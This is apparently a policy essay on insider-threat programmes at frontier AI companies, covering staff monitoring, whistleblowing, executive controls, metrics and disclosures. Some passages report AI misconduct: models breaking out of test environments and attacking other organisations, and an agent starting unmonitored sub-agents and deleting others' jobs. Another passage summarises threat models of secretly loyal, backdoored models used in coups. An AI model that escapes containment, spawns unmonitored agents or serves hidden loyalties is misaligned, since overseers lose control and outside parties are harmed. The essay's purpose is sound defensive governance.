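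This evidence is thin. One person answered for each organisation, usually someone who worked on insider threats and might easily have judged the workplace more kindly because it had few incidents. With so few organisations, a few unusual ones could have shaped the result. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that has suffered a theft may start treating its staff with suspicion. Better treatment would not stop a trained agent placed by a foreign state. It is still a reasonable way to try to reduce grievance and carelessness, and most of what it requires, such as competent managers and quick answers to complaints, is worth having anyway.

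Heavy monitoring could undo some of its own benefit. Chase Thiel, a management researcher at the University of Wyoming, and colleagues surveyed US workers and found that those under monitoring were more likely to break rules, for example by stealing office equipment or deliberately working slowly. Employers may monitor unruly workplaces more, so the researchers also tested whether monitoring causes rule-breaking, in an experiment with about 200 employees. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more on a task. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they feel watched. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

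In a 2022 analysis of 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance on average and was linked to slightly more stress. Most of these studies concern software that measures output, such as keystrokes or calls per hour. Logging every transfer of model weights is different, and few custodians would resent it if they knew why the log existed and could see their own entries. A company takes less risk if it closely monitors access to its most sensitive files and keeps other monitoring of staff light.

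### Consent and private life

Custodians accept a lot of intrusion, including questions about their debts and foreign contacts, a requirement to report their travel, and observation while they work. Their agreement means little if they would lose their jobs for refusing. The company can make it easier to refuse by keeping an equivalent post without privileged access open to anyone who does.

Before applying, candidates should also get a document that explains what they are agreeing to. It should list each check, who will read the results, how long the company will keep them, and which obligations continue after a person leaves the role. Candidates should have at least a week to consider it and show it to a lawyer or partner. If the company later wants to add a check, it should ask for consent again, and a custodian who objects should be able to step down on the same terms as anyone else.

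A workable rule is that the company may ask for personal information only if it can name how that information could lead to misuse of access. This allows questions about offers of work from foreign officials, but not about someone's religion, their partner's politics or whom they are dating. An affair might give a blackmailer leverage, but the company can ask whether anyone is putting pressure on the custodian without asking about the affair.

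Relatives need protection too, because they never agreed to be monitored. Prosecutors say that a chatbot account linked to Abdulrahman Alfozan's spouse was used to ask how to hide a recorder. An employer that searched spouses' accounts might catch something like that, but it would also read the private questions of hundreds of people who do not work for it. A company should not search these accounts, and police can seek a warrant if there is evidence of a crime. For similar reasons, it should give custodians separate work phones instead of installing monitoring software on their personal ones.

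### Leaving the role, and pay

A custodian who wants to stop should be able to do so at any time, without giving a reason and with no mark on their record. Keeping an exhausted person in the post because there are too few staff to cover the rota is bad for them and for security. If rotation already moves people out regularly, colleagues will speculate less about why someone left.

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, and a threat to those shares can make this right worthless and control people for years after they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Agreements for custodians should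 state that they keep the shares they have already earned whatever they do next, except in cases of proven theft or sabotage.

Pay during a suspension matters for the reason the French investigators gave in Lubitz's case. The company can also afford it. With ten suspensions a year, as in the earlier example, it would pay for 100 lost days. At $400,000 a year for about 220 working days, that comes to roughly $180,000, far less than the cost of one additional two-person rota. Staff should also be paid during medical breaks.

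If a custodian earns an extra $50,000 a year for the role and loses it on stepping down, they have a financial reason to hide an illness. The company could instead fix the bonus for the whole three-year term and pay it in full to anyone who leaves early for health or family reasons. A few people may take advantage of this, but losing some money to them is better than having them stay on duty for the bonus.

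### Staff who raise safety concerns

The employees who know most about a company's dangers are often the ones its insider programme watches most closely. A programme that can read messages, suspend access and open investigations could be turned on an employee who warns that a model is unsafe. An executive might do this deliberately, or a security analyst might start an investigation after noticing that the employee has been collecting documents. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks did not involve breaking the law.

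OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard such cases are to judge. The company dismissed him for allegedly leaking information. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He had earlier sent OpenAI's board a memo criticising the company's protection against theft by foreign states, and he said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

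Both accounts may be sincere. Sharing an internal document with outsiders breaks the rules at most companies, but many overlook it unless the person has also caused trouble for management. Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other staff decide for themselves whether it was.

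### What the law protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a company may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for such reports, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director a report accuses.

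SB 53's whistleblower protections have considerable limits. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a "catastrophic risk" must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will interpret that. They generally leave out contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, though an employee can also sue for damages.

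Another part of the law may be more useful to someone worried about weak security. LawAI points out that SB 53 protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of it, and that large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, including the parts on protecting weights from insiders. A custodian who sees the company ignoring the promised controls can therefore report a violation without estimating how many people might die.

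Federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals because it covers "substantial and specific" dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

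Grassley tried to pass his act by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take.

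### The warnings at OpenAI

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation from 2026, reports that two employees used internal channels to raise a concern, emailing top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees say no extra security followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

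Outsiders got a similar reception. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes all such reports seriously and has internal channels for safety issues, but recognises "a need to move faster". The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw some of the messages. The published account does not show how many other warnings OpenAI received and acted on, or whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attacks.

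The employees who spoke to the newspaper had no permission to do so, and SB 53 does not list journalists among the people whom staff may tell. Sayidali and colleagues, who use the same incident as an example, find it unclear whether current law would have protected even an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Staff who have tried the official channel without result must choose between silence and a leak. Answering warnings properly therefore helps to prevent leaks.

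### Separating a warning from a leak

A company should write down in advance which disclosures it will treat as warnings, giving as much weight to who receives them as to what they contain.

| Whom the employee tells | What they may pass on | How the company should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, the safety team, the anonymous channel or the board | Whatever is needed to explain the danger | As a warning, and never as an insider case |
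| A regulator, the police or the employee's own lawyer | The facts, and documents that support them, in confidence | The same |
| A journalist or the public | Their opinion and the general nature of the danger | As a matter for the personnel department, if it broke any rule at all |
| A competitor, a foreign official or a buyer | No confidential information | As a possible theft |

Staff can show that a company is being careless without handing over model weights, encryption keys or a full training method. Those can stay off limits in every row, and a regulator who has to examine them can do so at the company. Since 2016, US trade-secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover reports of dangers that are legal, so the company's own rules should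 protect them.

Public statements are the most awkward category. Some staff will describe a danger in enough detail to help an attacker, and the company has a legitimate interest in stopping that. But an employee who says in an interview that the company cut its safety testing short gives an attacker little help. Managers may still be angry, but the insider-risk team should not get involved.

The anonymous channel will not be anonymous if the company's monitoring software records who opened it. It should run on an outside service that staff can reach from their own phones, and the security team should exclude visits to it from the company's logs. In a small group, the content of a report may still identify its author. Only 12 people could describe a fault in the custodians' key ceremony, so the person who receives such a report should remove identifying details before passing it on.

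Investigators also need a check on their motives. Before the insider team opens an employee's messages, someone outside the team who can see the list of people who have raised concerns should review the evidence. Every case should go through this review, because reviewing only cases that involve people on the list would reveal who they are. The reviewer would ask whether the company has investigated others for the same conduct. If ten engineers have sent similar documents to outside colleagues and only the one who wrote to the board is under investigation, the case should stop until somebody can explain the difference.

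Raising a concern should not give anyone immunity. An engineer who reports a real danger and later copies the weights has still stolen them. The security team must be able to cut off access within minutes. In an emergency, the reviewer can approve this afterwards, provided that the employee keeps their pay.

Pressure to show results could blur these distinctions. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that would require the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers to report suspected espionage, unauthorised access and theft affecting their models. This rule would be useful, but a company without clear categories might log an employee's lawful report to a regulator as one of those incidents.

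Employees who raise a warning should also get an answer. SB 53's monthly updates are a minimum, and a month is too long if a test is due to start within days. The company could require a named executive to reply in writing within three working days, saying what will change or why nothing will. If the employee still thinks the danger is serious, they should be able to send both the warning and the reply straight to the board. Executives would then be on record as responsible for a decision such as running a test without more monitoring, and directors would learn of it before the test.

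## Checking the programme and the people who run it

Insider-risk programmes tend to miss the people with the most power. Founders and chief executives seldom go through the vetting they approve for others. System administrators maintain the software that enforces the rules, and the security team investigates other staff but not its own members. An employee's warning to the board achieves little if the person it concerns can ignore the board.

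### The security team and the administrators

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. In the late 1980s the FBI assigned him to study who might have betrayed its sources, so he was in effect investigating himself. He also searched the bureau's case files for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him.

An AI company can make it harder for security staff to misuse their access by logging every search they make of a colleague's messages or files. Someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor, then reads a random sample each month and matches each search to an open case. Any search without a case needs an explanation. Security staff and administrators should go through the same vetting as custodians, because they could do similar harm.

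*Control & Computer Security* (Kelly, 2025), an interview with a retired FBI agent, recommends keeping the insider-threat team slightly apart from the rest of security, much as a company separates its audit committee from its managers, because the two jobs can conflict. For example, a security chief who designed the access system has a reason to play down a case that exposes a flaw in it.

These arrangements still depend on people whom the chief executive can dismiss.

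### How leaders could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out orders, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that outperformed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

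Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, and this could happen on a smaller scale inside an AI company. Today, a chief executive who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs engineers to do it, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell the board. AI agents doing the same work might comply.

A model could also be secretly loyal to one person, working normally for its users but serving that person's interests when it matters. Whoever controls the training could plant this loyalty in much the same way as a hidden trigger. A government might then install the model in its armed forces without knowing whom it served. Like other tampering with training, the loyalty could also pass to later models.

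Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to gain influence until they were strong enough to stage a coup. Some private access already exists for ordinary reasons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company has a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intends only for internal use.

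Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that someone who planted a loyalty at one company could not control all of those systems.

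The argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and nobody has attempted such a coup, so it can't be tested against a real case. Taking over a country also requires physical control of places and people, which AI may be slow to provide. But the safeguards would have to be in place before such systems existed, because a leader who already had them could block the safeguards.

Sharing powerful systems also conflicts with RAND's advice to limit access, because each additional party has its own insiders. A company could reduce the conflict by letting outsiders query and test a model without giving them its weights. Its leaders would then no longer have exclusive access, and no new party would hold the weights, although some outsiders might misuse what they learned.

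Audits may also miss a model's hidden loyalty, because a tester who doesn't know which phrase or situation activates it could ask a million questions without finding it. Another way to look for it is to check who changed the training data and code, but this works only if the records are complete and the suspect doesn't control them.

Controls on leaders may help against both human plotters and an AI with harmful aims of its own. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human plot would make it much easier for such an AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

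### What can bind a chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, makes a recommendation for the whole industry that applies once AI can replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Developers should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on staff "up to and including the company's CEO".

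Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation unilaterally. Its plan for that stage includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. That stage may be close. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's internal model diagnosed 62.8% of a set of the company's past research problems, and that Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

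Logs may reveal a chief executive's misuse of an AI system only after it happens, so preventing it requires an approval system that the chief executive cannot override. The chief executive should not be an approver or be able to appoint one alone, and any change to the approval system should need the consent of someone outside the company's chain of command. Otherwise the chief executive could simply order the security team to switch it off.

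An outside key holder can enforce this, but only if the key cannot be rebuilt without the outsider's part. If the company uses an ordinary split key, where any two of three shares can rebuild it, the two shares inside the company are enough. Suppose instead that the key is 7, on a scale from 0 to 99 that wraps around to 0. The company picks a random number, say 52, for the custodians and gives the outsider 55. These add up to 107, which wraps around to 7. Someone with only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key, because any key from 0 to 99 is still possible. The custodians can then split their 52 so that any two of them can rebuild it, and a second outsider can hold a copy of the 55 in case the first is ill.

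The outsider, perhaps a board member or a specialist firm, could not judge 30 transfers a day, so their consent should be required only for a few rare actions, such as sending weights to a new site or changing who may approve transfers. The arrangement also has a large gap, because once the servers have decrypted a model for daily use, people inside can give it instructions without anybody's key. An executive could still use an unreleased model privately unless other controls prevented this.

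The outsider also has to be hard to replace. If the chief executive can choose a friend, the outsider's key adds little protection, so the board should make the appointment and announce any change well in advance. This safeguard fails where one person controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors cannot remove him against his will. Elsewhere, a board's formal power to dismiss the chief executive may not be enough. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman after most of the staff threatened to leave.

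Anthropic's policy gives the board a more limited role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and the plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

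The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. Anthropic promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for two executives to hide a weak argument. Staff can report breaches of the policy, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, though Anthropic's separate reporting procedure may cover them.

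Someone outside the company should also be able to tell whether anybody has altered the logs. The company can add a fingerprint to each log entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the newest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the auditor can prove it when someone rewrites older records. The fingerprints don't reveal what the entries contain. They also can't help the auditor detect actions that were never logged.

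### Measuring whether the programme works

The number of thefts is almost useless for judging a programme's quality. If each of 12 custodians has the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of attempting a theft assumed earlier, a company with no protection would still have a 98.8% chance of going ten years without an attempt. The company therefore needs measures that change before anything goes badly wrong, though each of these can also be misleading.

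| Measure | How it can mislead | What to look at as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical actions one person can still do alone | The list may be incomplete or padded | The worst action still on the list |
| Hours taken to remove access | The clock may start too late | Time since the access should have ended |
| Share of approvals that nobody read | Too few tests, or tests that are easy to spot | The number and difficulty of the tests |
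| False positives per year | A system that detects nothing has none | Share of planted incidents it detects |
| Voluntary self-reports | More reports may mean more trust or more trouble | Events the company learned of in other ways |
| Staff leaving privileged roles | Nobody leaving may mean that nobody dares to | Planned and unplanned departures, counted separately |

If a company lists 40 critical actions and one person can still do four of them alone, the figure is 10%. Adding 40 minor actions that already need two people would reduce it to 5% without making anyone safer. The company should therefore fix the list in advance and have somebody try each action with one person's credentials.

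An incomplete list is harder to notice. Anthropic uses outside platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to Mowshowitz, for almost a year about 50,000 people on these platforms used models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, because the system had marked their traffic as internal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

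A second problem on the same platforms shows how measuring only response time can mislead. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks, which the response time leaves out.

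Averages can hide a similar failure. If a company closes 19 departing employees' accounts within an hour and forgets the twentieth for 30 days, the median is still no more than an hour, so the slowest case matters more than the median.

The main difficulty in measuring how often approvers approve requests without reading them is the number of tests needed. If approvers refuse all 20 planted requests, the true rate of unread approvals could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate they would refuse all 20 about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted requests, all refused. A company that handles 30 real requests a day gets about 7,500 in a working year, so 300 planted ones would add 4%. That is manageable, but the measured rate is probably too low because real insiders disguise their requests better than most testers do.

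A fall in false alarms may only mean that the monitoring has become less sensitive. Mowshowitz reports that a second round of filtering in the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI models cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine ones. Anthropic knew this because it had measured both effects. A team that monitors staff should do the same by planting fake incidents and counting how many it detects.

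The number of self-reports needs to be compared with the number of events that staff should have reported. Suppose the company learns from published event programmes that ten of its privileged staff spoke at events sponsored by foreign governments, and that seven had reported it. This reporting rate is more informative than a rise in total reports from 40 to 60, which might come from a new reminder email. With only 12 custodians, a rise from one unplanned departure a year to two could easily be chance, so it is better for someone outside the programme to ask each person why they left.

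Managers will improve whatever number their bonus depends on, so someone outside the programme should collect the figures and give them directly to the board. Nobody's pay should rise when false positives fall.

### Exercises that test the system

As an example of a useful test, Kelly cites the US Transportation Security Administration's attempts to smuggle banned items past its own airport screeners. In 2015 the press reported that undercover testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests are easy to judge because everyone agrees what the screeners should have found.

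In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to have outside specialists simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders, and to place fake model weights on its systems (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a normal reason to open the fakes, so an alert that someone has done so deserves immediate attention.

A company could go further and ask an engineer with ordinary access to volunteer as the thief. The engineer gets two weeks to take a dummy file, labelled as model weights, out of the company. Only two people outside the security team know about the exercise. It shows whether the file got out, when anybody noticed and how long the response took. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends including scenarios in which a foreign intelligence service helps the insider, so the volunteer might work with professional hackers.

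Planted requests can also test whether staff will refuse a senior person. For example, the chief executive could ring an administrator at 10 p.m. and ask them to skip an approval because a launch depends on it. Afterwards, the chief executive would thank the administrator for refusing, or explain that they could have refused without being punished. An administrator who has been through this once may find it easier to refuse a real request, whether it comes from the chief executive or an impostor.

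Surprise absences should also apply to the people who run the programme. The company could suspend the head of security's access for a day without warning and have the deputy run the programme. If an investigation stalls because only one person can open the case files, the programme depends too heavily on that person, and nobody can check their work. The absent person should not be able to postpone the test, but a genuine emergency should end it.

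These exercises need their own safeguards. One person should be able to stop an exercise immediately. Staff should treat every alert as real until they hear otherwise, since a real theft might happen during an exercise.

### Why companies should not tempt their staff

A company could also test individuals by having an actor pose as a foreign buyer and offer a custodian money for the weights. Kelly considers it "highly unusual" to choose an employee at random for such a sting, and thinks investigators should first have reasonable suspicion about that person. In US criminal law, entrapment is a defence for people whom government agents induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. Kelly also points out that employees, unlike computer systems, have constitutional rights.

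Most of those protections restrict the government rather than private employers. They would still matter if a company ran a sting with the FBI. A company acting alone could be sued over privacy or wrongful dismissal, particularly in California. Choosing targets on a manager's hunch could also amount to discrimination.

The ethical problem with a sting is that it can lead people into wrongdoing they would not otherwise have committed. Suppose a company has 500 people in privileged roles, one of whom is an insider, and 2% of the other 499 would accept a skilful offer at a bad moment in their lives. The company would lead about ten harmless people into wrongdoing while looking for one insider. That insider may already have a buyer and would probably ignore a stranger. According to Kelly, recruiting a source takes skill and a long time, so a quick offer is a poor imitation of the real threat.

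Stings would also weaken the company's defences. Staff who knew about them might dismiss a real approach as another test and not report it, and a thief caught talking to a foreign agent could claim they thought the agent was an actor.

Phishing tests, in which a company sends its staff fake malicious emails, are widely accepted. Kelly admits to falling for one and has never heard of anybody losing a job over it. The fake approaches suggested earlier for staff training can work the same way if they stop after the first message, so that nobody has to turn down money.

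### What companies disclose about insiders

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies publish, and those publications vary in how clearly they address insiders.

| Company | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report, February 2026 | Its security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company |
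| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Its suggested measures for high-stakes internal use address a model that undermines human control |

Anthropic is the most specific. Its weights are under a standard called ASL-3, and in the February report, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes, Anthropic said that stopping sophisticated insiders would take investment in security "beyond what we've currently achieved". Until May 2025, according to its record of policy changes, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. That month it put the standard into effect and extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone working for a state.

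Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, and its definition of them includes custodians. The standard therefore mainly covers the staff who can do least harm, such as a disgruntled recruiter. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the weights are still at ASL-3 and attacks by nation states are out of scope, so the exclusion probably still stands.

OpenAI's statement sounds stronger because it mentions internal actors and the quoted passage makes no exceptions. But it describes what safeguards should achieve, and doesn't distinguish a careless engineer from a trained spy. Later reports of broad internal access at OpenAI are a reason not to read the statement as a description of the company's defences. Google DeepMind's passage is about AI models and does not indicate which human insiders its security could stop. Both documents date from 2025, so they may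 no longer reflect what either company does. Anthropic's admission is uncomfortable, but a government or a customer can learn much more from it.

The evidence proposed in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is far more detailed. It covers an insider's means, motive and opportunity:

- On means, companies would test how much more help their internal models give with weapons or hacking than public models do, and whether those models refuse harmful requests from staff.
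- On motive, besides the summary of vetting and security violations mentioned earlier, companies would report how many people they had flagged.
- On opportunity, companies would count the employees and contractors who can query a model, retrain it, copy its weights or use a version without safeguards. They would also describe their monitoring, breaches and tests against insiders.

Companies would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain anything they left out. They would report every three months, and within 14 days if a serious incident undermined the previous report. The paper acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders go beyond what the industry does now.

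One of the proposed measures, the number of flagged employees, is weak. The paper treats a low number as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough, but poor detection would produce the same number. Regulators should also ask for the results of planted incidents.

Anthropic's August report contains some of this evidence. Mowshowitz describes how an unmonitored employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring, and the company noticed only after the agent had deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring still did not cover all employees, a gap that an insider could have exploited.

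A company that says nothing in public about its protection may still be well protected. The paper recommends sending evidence about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of vetting and monitoring would help a thief. Regulators would then need enough expertise to challenge that evidence. Companies can still safely publish some facts, such as how many people can copy a model's weights. The public would learn a good deal from knowing that the number is 12 rather than 300, and a thief would gain little.
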